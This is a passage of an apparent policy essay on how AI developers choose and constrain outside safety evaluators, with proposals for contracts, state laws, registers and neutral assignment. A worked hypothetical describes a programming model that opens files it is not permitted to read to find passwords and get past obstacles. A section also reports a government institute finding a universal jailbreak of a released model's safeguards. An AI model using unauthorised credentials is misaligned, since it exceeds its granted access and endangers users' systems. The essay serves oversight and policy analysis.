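**Recent employment.** The checklist has a question about whether staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left last month can answer no. Bak-Coleman's example is Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and worked on its May report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't show his earlier job. The journal *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months, and a contract can do the same. It could also adopt a rule from American heart specialists' guideline panels, where members with certain industry ties can join a discussion but can't vote on the recommendations those ties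 affect. A former OpenAI employee could then explain how the company's systems work without deciding whether they are safe.

**Job offers.** One of METR's evaluators discussed a job with Anthropic while assessing it, and METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in the report, which the checklist did not require. A contract can bar the developer from recruiting anyone on the evaluation team until the report is out, and require disclosure of any earlier approach. A longer or broader ban would be unfair to staff and might break competition law. The developer can still hint that a job will be available later.

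Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A contract can require the evaluator to ask its large donors about their stakes and publish the answers, including any refusals. That would inform readers but wouldn't make the evaluator less dependent on the donors' money. The contract should also require the evaluator to disclose investments it has received from the developer's rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI later chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't prohibit the arrangement. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

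**Future access** is the hardest problem, because a developer can punish an evaluator by not inviting it back. A contract could cover the developer's next three frontier models and allow early exit only for listed reasons, such as a security breach. The evaluator would then keep its access to the second model even after a harsh report on the first. The pressure would return as renewal approached. Other developers also read the report before deciding whom to invite, and a contract with one company can't bind the rest. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, which would address the part of the problem that contracts can't.

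### Whether developers would sign

A developer could reject these terms and hire an evaluator who asks for less. The Frontier Model Forum recommends outside assessments only "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to its members. FAR.AI has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish non-confidential insights. But it also signs confidentiality agreements and says it often can't comment on its tests of unreleased models. If an evaluator with firm principles agrees to stay silent in exchange for early access, others will too.

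Still, developers have already accepted some of these terms. In 2026 METR published conclusions about four companies without needing their approval, and OpenAI agreed to let Transluce report refused requests. A well-known evaluator has some bargaining power because developers have promised the public independent evaluation and have few qualified evaluators to choose from, but a new firm that needs its first client has much less.

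Evaluators can reduce undercutting by adopting the same minimum terms. Apollo Research's norms include a commitment to help prevent a "race to the bottom" in evaluation quality. Each evaluator should decide for itself whether to refuse a developer, because agreeing to boycott one could raise problems under competition law. A shared minimum won't stop a consultancy that never adopted it from offering weaker terms.

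An evaluator can at least publish a blank copy of its standard contract and announce that it never tests unreleased models on weaker terms. Readers would then know the main conditions of every such test, even if the signed contract is confidential. An honest developer would have a reason to choose that evaluator, because a report that found no problems would be more convincing.

If the developer will accept only part of the contract, the evaluator should prioritize the public notice, the log of refusals, the statement about redactions and the right to explain an early ending. These clauses take little effort to follow and reveal few secrets, so a developer will struggle to justify refusing them. They also let readers give less weight to a weak test. The fixed publication date and the restarting clock are more valuable in a crisis, but they can make the developer miss a launch date. An evaluator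 that can't get even the four easier clauses should consider declining the work, since its involvement may improve the developer's reputation more than it improves safety.

### Ten days before a launch

Suppose Northfield is ten days from launching a programming model. After about three weeks of testing, its evaluator finds that the model sometimes looks for passwords in files it has no permission to open and uses them to get past an obstacle. This happened in 14 of 200 trials, so the true rate is probably between 4 and 11 percent. Northfield then retrains the model, which lowers the true rate to 2 percent, though nobody knows that yet.

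The weak contract requires Northfield's written approval for publication and keeps its own terms confidential. The strong one contains the clauses described above.

| Days before launch | Weak contract | Strong contract |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The evaluator tells Northfield's safety team, which asks it to tell nobody else. | The evaluator tells the safety team and sends its findings to the board's safety committee. |
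| 9 | The evaluator asks whether the model has also misused passwords inside Northfield. | The evaluator asks the same question in writing. |
| 8 | Northfield refuses by phone. | Northfield refuses in writing, citing its employees' privacy. The refusal goes in the log. |
| 7 | Northfield supplies the retrained model, with enough access for 50 trials. | Northfield supplies the retrained model. The password tests restart, with 600 trials planned over ten days. |
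| 6 | The evaluator runs the 50 trials and sees no misuse. | Northfield calls the change minor and asks the evaluator to stop after 50 trials. The evaluator appeals to the neutral person and keeps testing. |
| 5 | The evaluator drafts a report with both results. | The neutral person rules that retraining counts as a change. The evaluator sends Northfield a draft. |
| 4 | Northfield refuses to approve the first result, because it won't sell that version. | Northfield asks to cut the 14 transcripts and the 7 percent figure. |
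| 3 | The evaluator objects but has nobody to appeal to. | The neutral person lets Northfield cut the transcripts, which show how it stores passwords, but keeps the figure and a paraphrase. |
| 2 | The evaluator settles for one sentence in the system card. | The directors question the managers. Northfield decides to launch without the feature that lets the model work unsupervised. |
| 1 | Northfield finishes the system card. | The evaluator has completed 360 trials of the new version and seen misuse in 7. |
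| Launch | The card reads: "An external evaluator observed no misuse of passwords in the released model." | The evaluator publishes both results, the marked cuts and the refused request, and states that testing continues. |
| 3 days after | Customers are using every feature. | The evaluator reports misuse in 12 of 600 trials. The feature stays off. |

The sentence in the weak contract's system card is true, but it offers little reassurance. If the model's true rate of password misuse is 2 percent, an evaluator that runs only 50 trials has a 36 percent chance of seeing none. At that rate, if customers' tasks hit this kind of obstacle 10,000 times a day, the model will misuse passwords about 200 times a day. Northfield can hire another evaluator for its next model, and the first one can't tell anyone what happened.

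The strong contract didn't stop the launch or force Northfield to answer every question. Northfield chose to switch off the feature, but a more reckless company might have left it on and accepted the bad publicity. Northfield could also have ended the contract nine days before the launch, but the evaluator would then have been free to announce that it had lost access after finding a serious problem.

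## Laws and institutions that take choices away from the developer

A contract protects the public only if the developer signs it. Laws also apply to developers that would refuse to sign, and can give some of their choices to someone else. The laws passed so far mostly require developers to publish more, though Illinois will also require them to hire an auditor. More ambitious proposals would have an outside body pick the evaluator and collect the payment for the evaluation.

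The table compares these arrangements with testing by government institutes. A dash marks a point that the rules, or a proposal's main recommendations, do not settle.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who sees the full report | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developer, which explains its choice to a regulator | – | Developer, and the regulator if confidentiality terms allow | Developer, as a summary; evaluator if its contract allows |
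| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developer, if it hires anyone | – | Developer | Developer, as a summary |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developer | Developer, whatever the result | Developer | Developer, with redactions |
| Massachusetts proposal | Developer | Developer, unless a public or pooled fund exists | Developer | Evaluator, with redactions |
| Clearinghouse (proposed) | Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in, through fees | – | – |
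| Licensed verification organisations (proposed) | Administrator of a common fund | All covered companies, through compulsory fees | Developer and an oversight body; regulators and courts if action is needed | –, but the public gets a short standard statement |
| Government institute, by invitation | Developer and institute | Taxpayers | Institute and developer | Either |

### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and the Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign the Code must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate these models, in addition to testing the models themselves. The Code allows exceptions if a model is no riskier than an earlier one or if the developer searched for an evaluator and found none. The developer first judges whether an exception applies,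 but it must justify that judgement to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that checks compliance.

A signatory must also tell the AI Office why it chose its evaluator, and pass on the evaluator's reports as far as confidentiality terms allow. A developer can therefore still shop around for an evaluator if it can give the regulator a defensible reason for its choice. It can also withhold findings, because it helps write the confidentiality terms and must publish only a summary, and only when one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

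The AI Office is working on a plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. An evaluator should know the danger in question, be skilled at testing for it, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on October 21, 2026, describes a July workshop where experts from 19 organisations discussed the plan. Their suggestions included criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The AI Office says the plan is its current view and may change.

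Scores would make it harder for a developer to defend hiring a friendly but unqualified evaluator. They would help less when two evaluators are equally qualified but one is strict and the other lenient, because the developer could pick the lenient one and truthfully cite its high score.

### California and New York

Under California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million that releases a new frontier model must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

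Suppose Northfield privately hires three evaluators to test a new model, and two of them raise concerns about it. Under this template, Northfield could write that "three outside organisations contributed to our assessment" and give its own overall conclusion, without naming the three or reporting what each one found. It could also hire no outside evaluators, as long as it disclosed that.

The template does contain one rule against selective disclosure, a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Northfield might break that rule if it boasted about the one clean report and didn't mention the other two, though it could raise the defence that it had acted reasonably and in good faith. But someone would first have to find out about the other two reports, and neither law provides for an outsider to look for them.

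An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed the requirement in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's (2025) analysis of the narrower bill.

### Illinois's annual audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the governor signed the act on July 6, 2026, and that neither of the other two states requires an annual independent audit.

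The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law's rules on safety policies and disclosure, including whether it followed its own published policy for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor doesn't have to test any model. If Northfield's policy is weak or vague but Northfield follows it, the audit will find no violations.

The audit could still help against selective disclosure. It covers the duty to summarise outside evaluators' involvement and the ban on misleading statements, among other rules. The auditor is also entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. An auditor who asked Northfield for every outside report from the past year could find the two flags and describe the omission as a breach. An auditor who read only the published documents would miss them, and the law leaves the methods to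 general auditing standards that were not written for this problem.

Northfield would choose and pay this auditor. The law forbids payment that depends on the result, and bars an auditor if either the auditor or the developer has a financial interest in the other. It doesn't define "financial interest", though a shareholding must count. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a consultancy that makes money by installing the developer's models, as Accenture does with Anthropic's.

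Northfield could also drop an auditor before the report was finished and hire another. It must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving a report, but that deadline doesn't apply if it never receives one. The audit provision also doesn't require notice of a change of auditor. American companies have to give such notice when they replace their financial auditors.

The developer makes the redactions, on grounds that include trade secrets and public safety, and must describe and justify each one as far as secrecy allows. State officials get the redacted copy too, so the law doesn't guarantee that anyone in government will read the whole report. Every three months, developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their own models internally. These summaries are exempt from freedom of information requests, so the public won't see what officials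 learn from them about internal-only models.

Illinois defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A developer with a more efficient training method could build an equally dangerous model below the threshold, and the law's duties would not apply to it.

### The Massachusetts proposal

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate went further, in a section of a long economic development bill. The amendment, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), includes an annual audit much like Illinois's. It would also add a separate evaluation of the danger itself at least every 120 days, starting in 2027.

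The evaluator would assess each type of catastrophic risk from the developer's models, and how far the models could automate AI research. It would also review the developer's latest risk report and say whether the report was complete, whether its redactions were appropriate, and whether it disagreed with any of the report's claims. To do this, the evaluator would get the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to relevant questions. Developers would have to update the risk report at least every 180 days and cover any internal-only models that were materially more capable than anything they had released.

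The most important difference from Illinois is that the evaluator would publish the report within 30 days of delivering it, so Northfield could not hide a bad finding by writing a vague summary. Northfield could still ask for redactions on the permitted grounds, and the amendment doesn't name anyone to settle disputes over them.

Northfield would still choose its evaluator. Suppose the evaluator's questions make it obvious six weeks into the work that the report will be harsh. Northfield could end the engagement and hire someone else in time for the deadline, and the first evaluator would have delivered nothing that had to be published. But the amendment requires an evaluator, before accepting any engagement, to certify its independence to the state attorney general and list its funding and its other recent work for the developer. The attorney general would have two certificates but only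 one report, which would be a good reason to ask questions. However, the amendment doesn't require anyone to publish the certificates.

The 120-day schedule also leaves a gap because it isn't tied to releases, and leading developers release a new model about every two months on average. Northfield could launch a model just after one evaluation ended and sell it for almost four months before the next evaluation was due.

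Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reported that Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI opposed it. Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's policy work with US states, compared Illinois's audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking apart and rebuilding the engine. OpenAI warned that the Massachusetts reviews would slow the release of models that could defend against cyberattacks, and preferred a uniform standard in line with the Illinois law. Google also opposed the proposal, and safety groups sided with Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

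The amendment doesn't make a developer wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and Ryan notes that the state could not use the findings to halt development, which weakens the complaint about delay. But the evaluations would take up staff time, and it would be a real nuisance if several states each demanded their own. Anthropic has its own interest in supporting the amendment. It already publishes risk reports and has agreed to pay for outside evaluation, so the law would probably cost it less than it would cost a rival that does neither.

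The proposal may not become law. The House passed its version of the bill by 148 votes to 2 with no AI provisions, and negotiators from both chambers have been trying to agree since July 30 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). If they don't finish by January 5, 2027, the bill expires. In mid-November the House majority leader said he didn't expect the legislature to complete all 13 of its outstanding bills (Lisinski, 2026, *Lower your expectations*).

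### A public register of commissioned tests

None of these laws gives the public a list of the tests that developers have commissioned. California's AB 1405 sets up a state registry by 2029, but it will list AI auditors rather than their work. The public will be able to look up whether a firm is registered, but not whether a developer hired it and later dropped it.

A legislature could fill this gap, without deciding who should evaluate whom, by requiring the developer and the evaluator to each file a short entry before the evaluator gets access to an unreleased model, even for work they call a pilot. Each entry would name the developer, the evaluator and the danger being evaluated, and give the start date and the date a result is due. If only one of them filed, the mismatch would be visible at once. At the end, each would record whether the evaluator had published a report, delivered one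 privately or stopped early.

Code names would keep most news of upcoming models from rivals, as they would in a contract's public notice. For a very sensitive test, officials could keep the entry sealed until the model launched or a fixed period ended, whichever came first.

In the drug industry, the US government did not collect fines for missing trial results. A register of AI tests should therefore not rely on a busy regulator to notice missing results. The register's website could automatically mark entries as overdue, and the law could require every system card to list the entries for that model. Journalists could then do much of the enforcement by reporting on overdue entries.

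Under this system, Northfield could still choose a lenient evaluator and keep the text of a bad report private. It could no longer present one of three tests as the only one, the deception that caused the harm in the earlier example with three evaluators. Northfield might respond by commissioning fewer tests, so a register works better alongside a duty to test, such as the one in Massachusetts. The register also would not cover the developer's in-house tests, which are far more numerous than the outside ones.

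### Letting someone else assign the evaluator

Two proposals from autumn 2026 would take the choice of evaluator away from developers. The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to create a neutral clearinghouse, overseen by the government, to accredit AI auditors and assign them to audits. Participating developers would pay fees, some of which would help new auditors get started. The federation proposes using private auditors partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

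Its weak point is that the fees are opt-in. A developer that expected good results would join, and one that feared a strict auditor could stay out. Readers could treat staying out as a bad sign only if most developers joined. Otherwise, it would look like an ordinary business decision.

The second proposal comes from *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), which is about licensed private bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. All covered companies would have to pay into one fund, on a sliding scale. An administrator that neither the companies nor the evaluators controlled would assign evaluators to companies.

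If Northfield needed an evaluation, licensed organisations would bid by submitting plans that set out the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence they would need. A committee would reject inadequate bids before comparing prices. If several organisations qualified, they might take turns. Northfield could object to the choice if it documented a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but not because it expected a harsh report.

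If Northfield then refused to hand over some evidence, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. The evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so Northfield couldn't pass simply by withholding evidence. The fund would pay as the evaluator completed agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for finding more or fewer problems. It would keep a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the first evaluator could veto its use. These rules would give companies very little opportunity for evaluation shopping.

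Kalkar and colleagues' system would protect regulators from selective disclosure better than it would protect the public. Northfield and the body that licenses evaluators would see the full report, and a regulator or court would see it if action were needed. Everyone else would get a standard statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limits, along with anonymous findings pooled from many evaluations. Under the Massachusetts proposal, the evaluator would publish its report, with limited redactions.

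Kalkar and colleagues also want evaluators to look at everyday uses of AI, such as tutoring software in schools, instead of focusing on catastrophes at a few developers. Some of them work for evaluation organisations that would gain from a bigger market. They acknowledge that many of the bodies in their plan don't exist yet, including the fund administrator and the institutions that would certify evaluators.

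Legislators have moved much faster to license evaluators than to assign them to particular developers. In September 2026 California passed SB 813, which lets an organisation earn official status as a verifier by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers are not required to use a verifier. Connecticut has started a pilot with up to five such organisations. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce.

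### How deep the evaluation goes

An independent evaluation required by law can still be shallow. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support.

At the first level, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system, mostly querying it, and takes much of what the company says on trust. This can reveal obvious dangers, but not intentional concealment. At the second level, the auditor spends months or more, gets a partial view of the model's internals, interviews staff from several departments and repeats a sample of the company's own tests. This is the lowest level at which an auditor can expect to catch cherry-picked results. At the third level, the audit lasts several years, and the auditor may examine any system or decision and receives no payment from the company. The fourth level, which adds several separately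 chosen teams and surprise inspections, should detect even active deception by the company.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the first level was achievable immediately and the second within months. They guessed that the third might be ready by early 2027 and the fourth by late that year, if large investments began soon. They recommended the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

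Their rough cost estimates help assess the complaint that frequent evaluation is a burden. A first-level audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000. Three a year, about what Massachusetts would require, would cost at most $1.8 million, or less than 0.4 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered. Second-level audits would cost $1 million or more each. Time is the larger problem. A second-level audit takes months, so an evaluator on a 120-day schedule would hardly finish one before starting the next.

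The levels would make it harder to pass off a shallow test as a thorough one, provided that someone checks whether an audit meets the level it claims. Otherwise, Northfield and a friendly auditor could call three weeks of queries "level two". Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke the accreditation of auditors who did poor work. It would be modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies. The first two levels would still let a developer choose its auditor, but the third might not, because somebody else would have to pay.

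### When an outside finding could stop a model

In November 2026 Amodei published a second essay on slowing AI development, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law for frontier developers. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Anthropic had already shown members of Congress a draft bill. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the bill would let the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

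Under either plan, an outside finding would have consequences, which few findings have had so far. But either plan would also give developers a much stronger motive to shop for a favorable evaluator. A bad report now causes Northfield some embarrassment. If the same report could stop a training run, Northfield would have a great deal to gain from finding an evaluator who reached a different conclusion, especially if the law depended on a word as vague as "imminent". A legislature that gives evaluations this much power should first decide who picks the evaluator.

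### Government institutes as evaluators

Government institutes seem to avoid most of these problems. Taxpayers pay their staff, and a developer can't replace the UK AI Security Institute with a more lenient evaluator. But developers have mostly given these institutes access voluntarily.

The British institute tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and rated it the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI planned to sell it to the public anyway, relying on safeguards to refuse dangerous requests. In six hours, the institute's experts found a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting past those safeguards in general rather than for one request.

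OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own campaign with outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked all verified serious jailbreaks of this kind. The institute could not properly run its tests on the final version. OpenAI released the model and had no legal duty to wait for the institute or take its advice.

Transformer says the new safeguards may have worked well. The institute's warning seems to have improved the product, and the public heard about it. But readers had only OpenAI's own statement on the most important question, whether the fix worked.

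Developers also decide which governments to invite. That same month, according to Transformer, Anthropic was limiting its Mythos model to American organisations and the British institute, and central banks and intelligence agencies elsewhere worried about falling behind. CISA, the American government's own cybersecurity agency, reportedly had no access. A government institute that offended a developer could also be left without access, though it wouldn't go bankrupt, as a small firm might.

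Politics can also interfere. Transformer cites a report that the US Commerce Department chose a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher to lead CAISI, the American institute, then dropped him while he was completing the formalities of joining. Whatever the reason, an institute whose leadership depends on a minister's approval may hesitate to embarrass a company the minister likes.

A legal right of access would let outside evaluators test a model without the developer's permission. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a powerful general-purpose model in certain cases and evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so. Few other public bodies have a comparable power. New York is setting up a state-backed centre at Binghamton University to test AI systems independently, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program*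 (2026). Without a right of access, such a centre can be sure of testing only models that are already public.

In the GPT-5.5 case, a narrow power would have been useful. If a government institute finds a serious flaw before a release, the law could require the developer to give it a working copy of the repaired version and a few days to test it again. The institute could then publish whether the repair worked, without needing a veto over the release, and the developer would have to decide what to do knowing the public had seen the result.

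### Objections to the new institutions

The Trump adviser David Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported, meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The charge deserves attention because large developers can afford compliance departments and smaller rivals often can't, although the $500 million threshold in the state laws protects the smallest companies. Kalkar and colleagues worry about a less obvious form of capture, in which developers still decide which questions are worth asking, and evaluators who share their friends and opinions never think of different ones. Moving the money into a common fund wouldn't solve that problem, though the fund could seek out and pay evaluators from other backgrounds.

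The shortage of evaluators is probably the most serious practical objection. If eight developers each needed an evaluation every 120 days, and each evaluation took a team four months, eight qualified teams would have to work without a break. More would be needed if each danger required its own specialists. METR's study of a single question at Anthropic took eleven weeks. If a law demands more evaluations than good evaluators can carry out, bad evaluators will do the rest. Kalkar and colleagues suggest phasing in the requirements as methods improve, which is sensible but leaves developers in charge for longer.

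Neutral assignment also makes security harder. A developer that picks its own evaluator can choose one it trusts with its secrets, but under the fund it would have to admit whoever the committee sent. Kalkar and colleagues would have the licensing body vet evaluators and their staff, with legal penalties for leaks. The state bills rely on restrictions at the developer's offices. Illinois lets a developer limit note-taking and copying, and Massachusetts would allow the same limits if they were reasonable. The reasonableness requirement matters because an auditor who may not take notes will struggle to defend a disputed finding later.

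Finally, licensed evaluators may compete to be lenient. A licence guarantees a minimum standard, and if developers choose among the licence holders, the one that barely meets the standard may get the most work. Auditors in Gujarat could also lose their licences, yet many of them invented their readings. Some American proposals could make this worse. In Connecticut's pilot, a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a lawsuit, which makes a pass more valuable. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct, so careless evaluators would have less to fear.

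Massachusetts would let the attorney general rate evaluators on their rigour and their record of finding real problems, which could reward strictness. But the criteria also include feedback from developers, who may give the best marks to the evaluators who caused them the least trouble. It would be safer to have a second team repeat a random sample of each evaluator's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and to base decisions about who keeps a licence on the results. Kalkar and colleagues propose something similar, with random quality checks that affect future assignments. Nobody has tried this with AI evaluators, and it would take some of the best evaluators away from testing models.
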